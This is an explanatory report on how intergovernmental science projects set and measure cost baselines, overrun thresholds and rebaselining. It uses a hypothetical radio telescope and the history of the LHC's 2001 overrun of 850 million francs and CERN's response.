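# Cost-overrun limits and rebaselining in intergovernmental projects: the LHC, ITER and a joint AI laboratory

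## What do states approve when they fund a joint project, and what counts as an overrun?

Some research machines cost more than any single government wants to pay, so groups of governments build them together. Before work starts, they agree on what to build, when to finish it and how much to spend. The agreed budget often turns out to be too low, and the governments then have to decide whether to find more money, accept less than they planned or abandon the project. An AI laboratory funded by several governments would face the same decision. Most of the experience so far comes from three organisations: CERN, ITER and the European Space Agency (ESA).

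CERN, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the largest particle accelerator in the world according to *What is CERN?*, an introduction by the British research council STFC. Its 25 member states pay in proportion to national income. On CERN's scale for 2026 they owe a total of 1,232 million Swiss francs, of which Germany pays 20.4% and Estonia less than 0.2%. A Council in which each member state has one vote approves programmes and budgets, according to CERN's *Our Governance*.

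ITER is an experimental fusion reactor being assembled in southern France. By July 2026, engineers had installed the sixth of the nine sectors of its core (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026). Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States bear 9.1% each. Members provide about nine-tenths of this as in-kind contributions, which are components, systems or buildings supplied instead of cash. A Council of the seven members decides the total budget and approves the annual one (ITER, *Governance*).

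ESA builds satellites, launchers and space probes for 23 member states. Their ministers committed a record €22.3 billion at a Council meeting in November 2025, according to ESA (2025). All members pay for the mandatory programmes on a scale based on national product. Each state chooses how much, if anything, to put into the optional ones, such as Earth observation and launchers, according to ESA's *Funding*. The Space Review estimates that the optional programmes make up about four-fifths of the budget.

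### Envelope, baseline and contingency

Suppose four states, each paying a quarter, agree to build a radio telescope out of 100 identical dishes. They expect each dish to cost €10 million and plan to put up 20 a year for five years. The baseline is the agreed scope (100 dishes), schedule (five years) and cost (€1,000 million) against which they will measure progress. Nobody has built this kind of dish before, so the states add €100 million of contingency, which is money set aside for costs they cannot yet specify. The baseline cost plus the contingency, €1,100 million, is the financial envelope, the total that the states have approved.

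When states approve a financial envelope, they agree to a spending plan but don't yet commit all the money. ESA's treaty is unusually explicit about this. According to *Annex III*, in the copy that the Japanese space agency JAXA keeps online, states joining an optional programme sign a Declaration that sets out its phases, its timing, an "indicative" financial envelope, each state's share and the size of the first binding financial commitment. The money then comes through budgets that the participants vote on each year. So the telescope's four governments have agreed on €1,100 million as a plan and have paid very little of it.

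The contingency needs its own rules, or the project will treat it as ordinary budget. The European Commission's expert-group report *Cost control and management issues of global research infrastructures* (2010) recommends that partners agree on the contingency's size, purpose and release terms before construction. It also calls for a founding document that sets out what the partners must do if scope, schedule or cost later deviates from the plan.

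### Earned value, or how to tell early

The plan called for 40 dishes and €400 million of spending in the first two years. The project has spent €375 million, which is €25 million under budget, so a delegate who looks only at the accounts will see no problem.

But it has built only 30 dishes. Earned value is the budgeted cost of the work actually completed, here 30 dishes at €10 million each, or €300 million. Without this third figure nobody can know a programme's true status, according to GAO's *What EVM Is*, part of a cost guide from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. (EVM stands for earned value management.) Two ratios follow, and GAO's *Analyze Performance* defines them in this way:

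- cost performance index = earned value / actual cost = 300 / 375 = 0.80
- schedule performance index = earned value / planned value = 300 / 400 = 0.75

A value below 1 in either case means the project is doing worse than planned. Each euro spent has bought 80 cents' worth of planned work, and the project has done three-quarters of the work scheduled to date.

The cost index can also be used to forecast the estimate at completion, which is the project's expected total cost, including money already spent. GAO's *Project Future Performance* divides the budgeted cost of the remaining work by an efficiency index and adds the actual cost so far. For the telescope, using the cost index gives 375 + 700 / 0.80, or €1,250 million. Using the product of the cost and schedule indices (0.60) gives about €1,542 million, which GAO regards as a worst case because it assumes that catching up with the schedule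 will cost extra. The lower figure is close to a best case. GAO reports that once a programme is 20% complete, its cumulative cost index usually changes by less than 10%, and mostly for the worse. The telescope is 30% complete, so its funders can already be fairly sure that it will exceed its budget.

CERN's own term, "cost to completion", can mean an estimate of either a project's total cost or only the money still to be spent. For the telescope, those figures would be €1,250 million and €875 million, so it matters which meaning a document uses.

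The telescope's managers may insist that they can still finish inside the envelope. A delegate can check this by dividing the budget for the remaining work, €700 million, by the €725 million left in the envelope. The result is the efficiency the managers would need from now on, 0.97, and they have managed 0.80 so far. GAO's rule of thumb is that a gap of more than five percentage points between the two means the forecast is too optimistic.

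Earned value analysis is only as good as the data that go into it. When GAO examined 17 months of figures for the James Webb Space Telescope, both contractors' estimates of cost at completion were below the low end of GAO's own range, and the records included negative amounts of work done. Earned value also works only where managers can break a project into well-defined tasks, which is easier for a set of dishes than for much of a first-of-its-kind machine.

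### An overrun is a ratio

The overrun is the amount by which the estimate at completion exceeds the approved envelope for the same scope. As a percentage:

overrun = (estimate at completion − approved envelope) / approved envelope

For the telescope this is 150 / 1,100, or 13.6%. But an opponent of the project could honestly report 25%, and its director 8%. Suppose that €60 million of the forecast is general inflation, and that the four states' own laboratories lend engineers whose pay is outside the envelope. That pay was planned at €200 million and is now expected to reach €300 million.

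| What goes into the comparison | Forecast (€ million) | Approved (€ million) | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget without contingency | 1,250 | 1,000 | 25% |
| Budget without contingency, inflation removed | 1,190 | 1,000 | 19% |
| Full envelope | 1,250 | 1,100 | 13.6% |
| Full envelope, inflation removed | 1,190 | 1,100 | 8.2% |
| Full envelope plus staff | 1,550 | 1,300 | 19.2% |
| Full envelope, 12 dishes dropped | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0% |

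The spread comes entirely from choices about what to count, and real projects show the same thing.

The size of an overrun depends most on the date of the estimate it is measured against. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012) followed 37 projects through two stages. Between the formal decision to build and the start of construction, estimated costs rose by 19.7% on average. The projects then came in 4.5% below the estimate made at the start of construction, so measuring only from that date would hide the earlier increase. Even the formal decision may be too late a starting point, since politicians have often made up their minds earlier. In two case studies that Cantarelli and colleagues cite, the overrun was four to five times larger when measured from the informal decision.

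Inflation can make a similar difference. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) calculated overruns for the Olympic Games with and without it. Athens 2004 overran by 97% in nominal terms and 49% in real terms, and Beijing 2008 by 35% and 2%. The nominal figures compare bids that leave out future inflation with final accounts that include it. Many funding rules therefore sensibly treat a price-level variation, a change in cost caused by general inflation, separately from the overrun, although governments still have to pay it.

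Cutting a project's scope can make its costs look controlled. In the last row of the table, the states are paying the full price for only 88 dishes. Design changes that add to the cost are also disputed. The managers of two large bridge-and-tunnel projects, the Great Belt link within Denmark and the Øresund link between Denmark and Sweden, complained that a calculation of their overruns included design changes that politicians had approved, some of them for environmental reasons. They wanted to measure from a later budget, drawn up after those changes. Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter's *Megaprojects and Risk* (2003) reports the complaint but rejects it, on the grounds that the international standard is to measure from the estimate at the decision to build. The later budget is a fair baseline for judging the managers' own work, but the book's standard is better for a funder who wants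 to know whether the original price was right. The Commission's expert group found that late design changes after approval had been the biggest cause of cost increases and delays in research facilities, so a count that excludes them will miss a great deal.

Escalation here means growth in spending because each new project is larger than the last, although many authors use the word for overruns. If the four states finish their telescope and then order one with 200 dishes, their spending doubles without any overrun. OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023) finds that each generation of big-science facilities generally costs more than the one before, and that many funders report reaching a spending ceiling. In an AI laboratory, the equivalent of a new telescope would be a new training run, which is one continuous use of a computing cluster to produce a model.

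### Replacing the baseline

Once the forecast is €1,250 million, the old baseline is no longer much use for managing the telescope. Every monthly report will show a large shortfall, which will hide new problems. The project may therefore ask for a new baseline, as ITER's Director-General did in 2024. Replacing the baseline is called rebaselining. If the telescope gets seven years and €1,250 million, plus a new contingency of €100 million, the new envelope is €1,350 million.

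Rebaselining is often the right thing to do, but GAO's *Overtarget Baselines and Schedules* notes that in most cases the new baseline eliminates past variances, and that a programme which changes its baseline often can appear to be hiding its real performance. If the telescope ends up costing €1,450 million, it will have overrun its second envelope by 7% and its first by 32%. Both figures are correct, but the project will presumably prefer to report the 7% figure.

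The important question for the funders is whether the new baseline comes with a reapproval, meaning a new decision by the states to continue after costs have changed, or is only a technical update that they note.

### Why states find this harder than a single government

Within a single government, someone usually has the authority to decide what to do about an overrun. US law, for instance, requires the heads of federal agencies to determine whether programmes that are significantly over budget are still needed, and termination is one of the options. A finance ministry can also move money from one programme to another.

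An intergovernmental project has no common treasury to cover an overrun. When the LHC turned out to need about 850 million Swiss francs more than planned, the money could come only from CERN's existing budget, loans or the member states. Each state has its own budget cycle and parliament, and a minister who agrees to an increase in June may be unable to pay it until the following year. The states' shares of an overrun also differ widely. Under the 2026 contribution scale, an extra 100 million francs at CERN would cost Germany about 20 million and Estonia about 170,000. The thirteen smallest contributors hold a majority of the Council's 25 votes but pay about an eighth of the budget. This may help explain why the Council aims for near-unanimity even though most decisions require only a simple majority.

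In-kind contributions also make overruns harder to track. Each ITER member has a Domestic Agency, with its own staff and budget, that buys the components the member has promised. If a component costs more than expected, the extra cost can fall on that agency and never appear in the central accounts. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that the expected cost of Europe's share had grown by €4.2 billion, to €25.8 billion, by October 2025. That month, a warning from the European Court of Auditors cast doubt on whether the EU could pay it.

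### Three ways to respond

The telescope's owners can do one of three things, or some mixture of them.

They can pay more. Each state's share of the remaining cost rises from €181 million under the old envelope to €219 million.

The states can reduce or delay the project. At the current price, they can buy 88 dishes with the old budget. Or they can keep paying €220 million a year, as planned, and get all 100 dishes after about six years instead of five. Delay appeals to governments because no single year's budget goes up, but an extra year of staff and site costs would push the total above €1,250 million. ESA's members made a broadly similar cut before work had begun. In November 2025 they subscribed €2.976 billion of the €3.773 billion that ESA wanted for exploration, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Member States Pledge Record Level of Funding*, and left the agency to propose how to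 adjust its programmes.

The states can also stop, either together or one at a time. If they all stop, they have 30 dishes and a bill for €375 million. If one state leaves and owes nothing further, the other three must each contribute €292 million instead of €219 million, a third more. That might well persuade another to leave. For this reason, the Commission's expert group wanted founding agreements to include an exit clause, with protection for the partners who stay.

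Without a rule that forces a decision, governments can put off this choice for as long as the annual budgets keep the work going. An overrun threshold is a level of overrun, usually a percentage, at which a rule requires or permits the funders to decide again; ESA's treaty sets it at 20%. The threshold determines when the states have to choose a response but leaves the choice to them.

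## How did the LHC come to cost more than CERN's Council had approved?

The LHC steers two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring and makes them collide. CERN had already dug the tunnel for an earlier collider, LEP. The expensive new part was the 1,232 superconducting magnets that bend the beams. No accelerator had used magnets so strong, and CERN expected them to account for nearly half the price.

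### What the states agreed to in 1994 and 1996

The Council approved the LHC by consensus on 16 December 1994. The member states wanted to build it within a constant budget and without relying on money from non-members, so they chose a two-stage project (CERN, 1994). A weaker collider would start in 2004, and CERN would add the remaining magnets by 2008. The member states' contributions would not rise with inflation from 1995 to 1997, and would then rise by 1% a year, while the planners assumed inflation of 2%. At 2% inflation throughout, the contributions would have lost about 15% of their real value by 2008. Foà (1995), then CERN's research director, called the financial constraints "severe" in *Meeting an Unprecedented Challenge* and expected CERN's staff to shrink from 3,000 to 2,300 within ten years.

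The drafts of the approval resolution contain no price. The June 1994 draft, the CERN Council's *Approval of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) Project*, adds the collider to CERN's "basic programme", as does the Council's revised draft from that December. The states were more careful about their annual contributions to CERN. The June papers proposed to treat planned contributions as firm, so that the Council could lower them by a two-thirds majority but could raise them, other than for inflation, only if no state objected.

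Two years after the Council approved the LHC, the member states lowered their contributions. In August 1996 Germany, struggling with the costs of reunification, said it needed to pay less, and it later threatened to leave CERN and rejoin on different terms. Britain also wanted steep cuts. According to Physics Today's *CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now and Pay for It Later* (1997), the two countries supplied more than a third of CERN's annual budget of 938 million francs. Budget decisions needed the support of states paying 70% of the contributions, so Germany and Britain could together have blocked any budget.

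On 20 December 1996 the Council cut all member states' contributions below the 1994 plan, by 7.5% for 1997, 8.5% for the next three years and 9.3% from 2001. At the same meeting it decided to build the full-strength LHC in a single stage by 2005, three years sooner than planned, because the United States, Japan and other non-members had offered to help. CERN (1996) announced that management could spread the LHC payments until 2008 and that funding for the project would be "preserved", so the rest of the laboratory would have to absorb the cut.

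Estimates of the cut's size differ. Roger Cashmore, CERN's research director for colliders, put it at 900 million francs in *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (Physics Today, 2001). Luciano Maiani, who sat on the Council in 1996 and became CERN's Director-General in 1999, put it at 600–700 million in the oral history *The LHC Timeline* (Maiani and Bonolis, 2017). Applying the percentages to a flat budget of 938 million gives a total cut of about 750 million by 2005 and about 1,000 million by 2008, so the two estimates may cover different years.

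The price of the accelerator was now 2.6 billion francs, which covered materials but not CERN's own staff and included no contingency. "We have no contingency, and some things can't be controlled," the Dutch delegate Bernard de Wit told Physics Today at the time, though he added that on paper it all worked.

### Where the 850 million francs came from

On 19 September 2001 Maiani told the Council's Finance Committee that CERN needed another 850 million francs for the LHC. Physics Today gave this breakdown, in which the smaller items are what remains after the rest:

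| Item | Extra cost (million francs) |
|---|---|
| Magnet assembly | 180 |
| Unplanned magnet prototypes | 150 |
| Outside contractors | 150 |
| Computing | 120 |
| Cavern for the CMS detector | 70 |
| CERN's share of the detectors | 50 |
| Shortfall in money from non-member states | 50 |
| Smaller items | 80 |
| Total | 850 |

Maiani's own figures are slightly different, with 140 million for prototypes and 150 million for computing.

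The two magnet items are connected. In 1999 CERN sought bids for a first batch of magnets, and companies asked for about twice the planned price. Lyn Evans, who led the LHC project, thought they were charging for risks they did not yet understand, and advised rejecting the bids. CERN instead spent more on research and prototypes, hoping that experience would make the companies more confident. This partly worked. When CERN sought bids for the full order in spring 2001, they were much lower than in 1999 but still 30% above the plan, and CERN had to accept them. Some of Physics Today's sources suspected the manufacturers of inflating their prices.

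The cavern cost more because of ordinary bad luck. An underground river ran through the site of the CMS shaft, so engineers had to freeze the ground with liquid nitrogen before they could dig. Computing costs also rose, because physicists realised they would need far more computing to analyse the collisions than anyone had budgeted for.

### 18%, 20% or 33%?

The whole 850 million francs is 33% of 2.6 billion. Maiani preferred a figure of 18%, because only 480 million was for things in the original LHC budget. CERN had expected to pay for the other 370 million out of its general budget.

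Maiani's figure is the better measure of an overrun in the strict sense, because the 2.6 billion had never included computing or CERN's share of the detectors. The 33% figure compares the cost of a larger project with the price of a smaller one. But the collider could produce no physics without detectors and computers, so CERN still had to pay for them, and in 1996 the states had cut the general budget it was counting on to do so. The 850 million was therefore the relevant figure for a finance ministry that wanted to know how much money CERN lacked.

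The 20% figure came from the chairman of the Committee of Council, where delegates prepare the Council's decisions. The chairman's summary, reprinted in CERN's *Message from the Director General Final costs to completion of LHC* (2001), puts the total cost, including money already spent, "some 20% higher" than the 1996 budget. This was probably 18% rounded up, since an increase of 850 million would be 20% only if the budget were 4.25 billion. Physics World's *CERN to find funds for costly collider* (2001) repeated the 20% but gave a new accelerator cost of 3.7 billion, which implies an original price of about 3.1 billion rather than 2.6 billion.

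Maiani also showed the Finance Committee an even larger total, above one billion francs, which included future work such as research for the next collider. The reaction was "like an atomic explosion", he recalled, and the Dutch delegate asked him to resign immediately. Maiani later decided that presenting all the costs together had been a clear mistake.

CERN had no rule like ESA's 20% limit. If it had, the result would have depended on the count:

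| What goes into the count | Extra cost (million francs) | Share of 2.6 billion | Over 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the original LHC budget | 480 | 18% | No |
| The chairman's estimate | about 520 | "some 20%" | Unclear |
| Everything CERN needed for the LHC | 850 | 33% | Yes |
| The same, plus future research | over 1,000 | over 38% | Yes |

On Maiani's count, the project would have stayed 40 million francs below the limit, and no state could have demanded a fresh decision. Adding only the 50 million for the detectors would have put it over. The accounting for the prototypes made an even larger difference. CERN had planned to charge them to the general budget but ended up including them in the LHC's costs, which alone added more than five percentage points to the overrun. Management could therefore have avoided a vote by choosing which costs to count, without falsifying anything.

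The LHC's cost may also be impossible to isolate. In *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN*, Schopper (2015), who ran CERN for most of the 1980s, points out that the collider depends on LEP's tunnel and on a chain of older accelerators with their own research programmes. He concludes that the additional spending on the LHC can hardly be its true cost.

Percentages also hide the absolute size of an overrun. Maiani (2002), in *Changing the culture of big science*, observes that LEP had overrun by a similar percentage, but the LHC cost three times as much. He concludes that big projects must measure contingency in absolute terms. An overrun of 850 million francs would have been a crisis whatever percentage of the LHC's cost it represented, because it equalled about 80% of the 1,060 million budget that the Council approved for the whole laboratory for 2002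 (CERN 2001).

### Why the Council learned so late

Ian Halliday, a British delegate, asked, "How did they get into this without warning us earlier?" One reason is that CERN's management did not know the full cost either.

CERN's estimates were too low from the start, partly because of a practice Maiani calls "planning for success". If a group said it needed 100, its managers would write down 80 and leave the group to find the savings. Maiani tried this again in 2001, but the groups refused to sign for the lower figure.

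Some costs had never appeared in any LHC estimate. CERN had counted installation, waste disposal and upgrades to the older accelerators that feed the LHC as general laboratory expenses, and nobody had added them up. It had also left staff salaries out of its cost calculations, which made it hard to tell whether doing a job in-house was cheaper than paying a contractor. When CERN included staff costs in December 2002, they made up about 1.06 billion francs of a total cost to completion of 4.8 billion, including money already spent.

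Information did not always reach the Director-General. During the 2001 review, Maiani discovered that Evans had spent 120 million francs on prototypes with the permission of the previous Director-General, Chris Llewellyn Smith. Maiani remembers saying, "You could have told me before."

Outside reviewers had not spotted the problem. In June 1996, CERN (1996) quoted an assessment in which the US Department of Energy found "experienced and technically knowledgeable management in place" and expressed confidence that the project would succeed. The Department was right about the engineering, but its assessment predated the budget cut.

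The timing in 2001 is harder to excuse. According to CERN's message to staff, the cost review began in March and finished at the end of August. In June, while the review and the main magnet tender were both still in progress, management produced a medium-term plan and a long-term projection that did not include the new costs. Three months later it announced the extra 850 million, and it had to replace both documents. The final total did not exist in June. But management had known since 1999 that the magnets might cost far more than planned, and a provisional range would have been more useful to delegates than a plan based on the old price. (Maiani's recollection, fifteen years later, was that he asked for an overall estimate only in September. The message to staff dates from the time and is probably more reliable.)

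A 20% threshold would not have helped in June, by any of the measures in the table, because such a rule depends on an honest forecast and the Council did not yet have one.

### Who was to blame?

The delegates blamed management. Hermann Schunck of the German research ministry, the Council's vice-president, said that CERN had not taken the tight budget seriously enough, and that the new programmes it had started proved this. Halliday criticised one of these programmes, a beam of neutrinos aimed at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. *CERN Outlines Plan to Pay for LHC* (Physics Today, 2002) reports that he doubted CERN had ever had the money or the staff for it, and complained that a lower priority had received funding while the LHC was "passing the bowl around".

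CERN's managers and staff blamed the 1996 terms. Cashmore called the budget cut "an extra present" from the Council to people who were already trying to build a new kind of accelerator. Staff had warned at the time that the budget was draconian, and they had taken a pay cut to help meet it. Maiani admits that the directors, at least half-consciously, blamed the Council too. They felt that large projects everywhere had hidden their overruns in the general budget, and that the Council had drained CERN's. Maiani later decided that they were wrong, because CERN had accepted the terms and promised to deliver. In November 2001 he apologised to the Finance Committee and accepted full responsibility.

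The Council appointed an External Review Committee under Robert Aymar, the head of ITER, to investigate the overrun. Its report, as quoted in CERN (2002), found "serious weaknesses" in cost awareness and control, contract management and financial reporting. According to Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002), the committee placed the blame squarely on the managers.

Aymar himself named two root causes in CERN Bulletin's *A view from outside*. CERN's staff had tried to make the physics and technology as perfect as possible without thinking about cost, and from 1996 onwards the laboratory had not given the LHC the priority it needed, because LEP and other programmes were going so well. He also told Physics Today that the trouble began with the 9.3% budget cut, whose consequences nobody had realistically taken into account.

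Each side has a good case about a different part of the problem. The cut does not explain the higher cost of the magnets or the costs caused by the river under the CMS shaft. An overrun on the machine was likely because the technology was untried and the budget had no contingency, and the Council knew both when it approved the price. A 20% contingency would have covered the 480 million francs, but it would also have raised the price to 3.1 billion in a year when Germany was threatening to leave, which may be why nobody insisted on one.

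The cut matters more for the other 370 million, which CERN had hoped to absorb elsewhere. The delegates' complaint is stronger here, because management had nearly five years to work out what the laboratory could no longer afford. Maiani says that after the 1996 meeting "essentially, everybody immediately forgot about the cut". The Council forgot it too. CERN Council's *Resolutions of Council, Committee of Council, Finance Committee, Scientific Committee and ECFA* lists the neutrino beam to Italy under December 1999, the year of the first alarming bids for the magnets, and delegates later cited that beam as evidence that CERN was not serious about its budget.

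## What did the CERN Council do about the overrun?

CERN's management hoped the member states would cover part of the missing 850 million Swiss francs, and Maiani asked them to raise their contributions by 4%. Physics Today reported that delegates disliked the idea but seemed open to a smaller rise. A 4% rise would have brought in roughly 40 million francs a year, so it would have taken about twenty years to close the gap on its own. The request also came at a bad time, because Britain had just submitted a research budget that ran to 2006 and many European governments were spending more on security after the attacks of 11 September.

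According to CERN (2002), the Council told management in September 2001 to draw up a budget and schedule for finishing the LHC with no increase in contributions. Cancelling the project does not seem to have been a serious option. Schunck told Physics Today, "We are not in an SSC situation," referring to the Superconducting Super Collider, an American rival that the US Congress had cancelled in 1993.

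So the money would have to come from CERN's existing income, and the Council needed a way to make sure that management found it.

### The freeze

On 14 December 2001, the Council approved the contract for the LHC's bending magnets and set up the External Review Committee. It also approved a budget of 1,060 million francs for 2002 but froze 5% of it, or 53 million, until management had shown how it would fit its spending to new medium- and long-term plans. CERN Courier's *CERN reacts to increased LHC costs* (2002) called the freeze an "unusual step".

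In March 2002 management outlined its savings, and the Council released 20 million francs so that CERN could run normally until the summer. On 21 June the Council considered a fuller plan and voted unanimously to release the other 33 million, as CERN told its staff in July.

The freeze worked as a deadline, and management delivered the first proposal it had promised for March and the full plans it had promised for June. But the threat behind it was weak. The 53 million francs equalled about 6% of the overrun, and they came out of the LHC's own share of the materials budget, according to CERN's *Proposal for the Unblocking of the Remaining Withheld Part* (2002), so a long freeze would have slowed the project that the Council most wanted to finish.

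The freeze didn't produce larger savings either. In March Halliday complained that the proposed savings were only a third to a half of what CERN would need to finish on schedule. The plan that came back in June still totalled 500 million francs, and the Council welcomed it.

The Council also released the last of the frozen money six months before the decision on how to finance the rest of the LHC. According to CERN's (2002) summary of the June papers, delegates were to approve overall figures only for 2003 and simply take note of the estimates for later years.

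### The External Review Committee

The committee had nine members. Aymar, the chairman, picked from names that the member states put forward. The committee included John Peoples of the American particle physics laboratory Fermilab and several European physicists, but also an official from the French finance ministry and managers from research organisations in Germany, Sweden and Switzerland.

The Council asked the committee to examine the LHC (the accelerator, the experimental areas and CERN's share of the detectors) and CERN's other research. It did not ask whether CERN should continue with the LHC. The committee had about five months, with an interim report due in March 2002 and the final one in June. Aymar told CERN Bulletin that the whole committee met six times, for two or three days each time, while smaller groups talked to people at every level of the laboratory. Some staff came to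 the committee unofficially.

Five internal task forces worked at the same time, under senior CERN staff. Their job was to find out how much the laboratory could give up before the cuts began to damage the LHC itself. (Management also hired the advertising company Saatchi & Saatchi to help it talk to the Council. Maiani thought this was money well spent.)

Aymar already had ties to CERN. In November 1993 he had chaired an earlier review of the LHC, which judged the basic magnet design realistic, and in December 2002 the Council chose him as CERN's next Director-General. The 2002 report blamed CERN's managers for the crisis, but its proposals were close to what they were already planning. Maiani later said that the committee's real function had been to certify for the Council that management's proposals were sound, and the Council noted with pleasure how well the two sets of proposals agreed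 (CERN, 2002). The certification was still useful, because delegates who had lost confidence in management's figures in September needed somebody else to vouch for the figures before they could defend the plan at home.

The committee made about 20 recommendations. The most important financial ones were that CERN should report earned value, count staff and materials costs together, and set aside a contingency.

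The committee wanted the LHC to take priority over all of CERN's other scientific work. It recommended shutting down the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS), then CERN's largest working accelerator, for a long period and moving many staff from the older Proton Synchrotron (PS) to the LHC.

The case for earned value was strong, because CERN had made no new cost analysis of the LHC between 1996 and 2001, even though the project had changed a great deal. Aymar (2010), in *The end of an ERA*, a talk for Evans's retirement, added that the project office had been too small for the job. There had been many committees and documents, but much of the information was redundant and had no clear link to any decision. Aymar said that earned value finally let Evans keep control of cost, schedule, performance and available staff for each group. Readers might discount this praise a little, because Aymar's own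 committee had recommended the tool. Management had begun to introduce earned value by June 2002, before the Council received the final report.

The Council also wanted financial information that did not depend on the Director-General. In June 2002 it appointed a group to plan an independent audit committee, and in March 2003 it agreed to create one. According to CERN (2003), the committee had four members, two of whom had served on the External Review Committee, and its job was to review CERN's procedures, "especially in finance", and report to the Council. Auditors who answered to the Council would have had a better chance of noticing the prototype spending that surprised Maiani in 2001.

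### Who paid

CERN announced in 2002 that it would redirect 500 million francs to the LHC, but the slides in Maiani (2014), in *Making the LHC*, show savings of only about 300 million. The difference is probably due to earlier cuts. A January 2002 table in the slides puts the extra costs at 887 million francs, slightly more than the 850 million of the previous September. Management had already decided on cuts worth 187 million, mostly by charging the prototypes to the laboratory's general budget over several years, which left about 700 million to find. Adding the 300 million in savings brings the total cuts to about 490 million, close to the official 500 million.

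The remaining 400 million francs came from extending payments for the LHC from 2008 to 2010, at about 200 million francs a year. CERN's income would stay at the level already planned, so no state had to contribute more, which is presumably why the states preferred this to Maiani's 4%. But their contributions in 2009 and 2010 would now buy less new research.

The start of the LHC also moved, from 2005 or 2006 to 2007. In December 2001 Maiani had said, "A delay to ease the financial situation would not be acceptable." Three months later management proposed a delay, citing slow production of superconducting cable. The manufacturers could indeed barely finish by the end of 2005. But the delay was also very convenient, because it let CERN spread its spending on computers over six years instead of four and gave it time to move staff from other accelerators. Maiani has said he saw this possibility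 as early as October 2001.

Most of the cuts were to research outside the LHC. Management planned to reduce the running time of CERN's existing accelerators by up to 30% a year until the LHC started, and to shut down the PS and the SPS for the whole of 2005, according to CERN Courier's *CERN prepares to focus on the LHC* (2002). It cut fellowships for visiting scientists and contracts with outside companies. It also reduced research on future accelerators to minimal work on a single project, a design for a linear collider called CLIC. Two successful series of experiments, with heavy ions and with particles called neutral kaons, were to end in 2004. By June 2003 Maiani was describing the non-LHC research planned for after 2005 as "a bare minimum".

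Some of the savings were tiny. Staff now needed approval from two levels of management to get a telephone or a printer, whatever the price, and nobody could buy furniture.

About 1,200 staff demonstrated outside the March 2002 Council meeting because they wanted the member states to pay part of the bill. Friedrich Dydak, a CERN physicist, thought 10–15% of the programme should go to other interesting projects to keep the laboratory alive. He had pointed out earlier that only half of particle physicists wanted to work on the LHC. The theorist Alvaro De Rújula feared that CERN would turn into "a mere accelerator-building company". Michel Spiro, who had just joined CERN's scientific policy committee, told Physics Today that it was "a bit frightening" to see such a creative laboratory concentrate on one project until 2010.

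Halliday had little patience with this, since CERN had known for six years that the LHC came first. Maiani conceded that the plan under-used CERN's potential for research, which the External Review Committee called "the price to pay" for the LHC. The loss is hard to measure because nobody knows what the cancelled experiments would have found. The neutrino beam to Italy, which Halliday had criticised, survived, possibly because Italy and several other countries had put their own money into it.

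### Borrowing from Europe's bank

Even with enough money in total, CERN was going to run short of cash in the middle of the decade. Most of the magnets and cable would arrive within a few years, and manufacturers expect payment soon after delivery, but the contributions came in evenly until 2010.

CERN had solved the same problem with LEP by borrowing from a group of commercial banks, but this time the banks offered only expensive loans. Maiani learned of an alternative at an informal dinner in Brussels, where he asked the European research commissioner, Philippe Busquin, how Europe would pay for the peak in ITER's spending. Busquin replied that the European Investment Bank, which belongs to the EU's member states, would lend the money. CERN then approached the bank and in December 2002 signed a loan of €300 million at 4% interest. The Council had already foreseen a loan when it approved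 the LHC in 1996, according to CERN (2002).

Switzerland helped in a similar way by offering to pay 90 million francs of its future contributions early. It was the only state to offer any money that spring. The loan and the advance moved the cost to the end of the decade without reducing the overrun, and the loan added interest of up to €12 million a year.

### The new baseline and its contingency

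On 13 December 2002 the Council unanimously endorsed a Baseline Plan for 2003 to 2010, which replaced the 1996 financial framework. CERN (2002) announced that the LHC would start in April 2007 and would take most of CERN's resources until then. This rebaselining included a real reapproval, since the states voted on the new schedule and cost together and knew what they would have to give up.

The new cost to completion, including money already spent, was 4,802 million francs. Maiani presented this figure to the Finance Committee as an absolute ceiling.

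| Item | Million francs |
|---|---|
| Machine and experimental areas | 3,077 |
| Tests and preparation for running | 264 |
| Upgrades to the older accelerators that feed the LHC | 71 |
| Price rises in contracts | 191 |
| Contingency | 140 |
| CERN staff | 1,059 |
| Total | 4,802 |

The new total was 2.2 billion francs more than the 1996 price. The machine and experimental areas account for 477 million of the difference, almost exactly the increase that Maiani had reported in 2001. The other 1.7 billion covers items that CERN had previously left out or paid for from other budgets. Including them made the total a more accurate price for the LHC. It also gave the Council a better baseline, because management could no longer make the LHC look cheaper by charging staff or injector upgrades to the rest of the laboratory.

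The contingency of 140 million francs was small, only 6% of the roughly 2.3 billion CERN still had to pay for materials. Management proposed to deal with inflation separately, which would leave the contingency for unexpected costs. CERN's *Indexation of the Expenditure Budget during the LHC Construction Period* (2002) set out a procedure for adjusting the budget to price rises from 2003 until the end of construction. According to the agenda in CERN's *CC 255* (2002), delegates discussed this procedure, the contingency, the baseline plan, the bank loan and the audit committee at a single meeting on 12 December, the day before the Council's decision.

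CERN's *LHC Contingency* (2002) asked the Council to approve a procedure for using the contingency. Management then reported each year to the Finance Committee, where the member states' delegates sit. CERN's *LHC Contingency* (2003) stated how much contingency was left and asked the committee to approve a transfer of 24.9 million francs to the LHC's budget. Papers with the same title and similar requests followed in 2004, 2005 and 2006.

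| Year | Transfer requested (million francs) | Left from 140 million if approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 24.9 | 115.1 |
| 2004 | 21.2 | 93.9 |
| 2005 | 33.2 | 60.7 |
| 2006 | 21.8 | 38.9 |

If the committee agreed each time and management made no other withdrawals, CERN had used a little over 70% of the contingency by the end of 2006. The last bending magnet arrived that November, so that pace was reasonable.

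The four requests total 101 million francs, less than CERN had spent on the prototypes without telling the delegates. Management now had to ask them for the money in yearly portions. The procedure also gave delegates an early warning, which they had lacked before 2001. If half the contingency had been used in the first year, they would have known that the new estimate was wrong while they could still act. But the procedure governed only the 140 million francs and did not oblige the Council to decide anything about the LHC as a whole if that money ran out.

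### What the LHC cost and when it started

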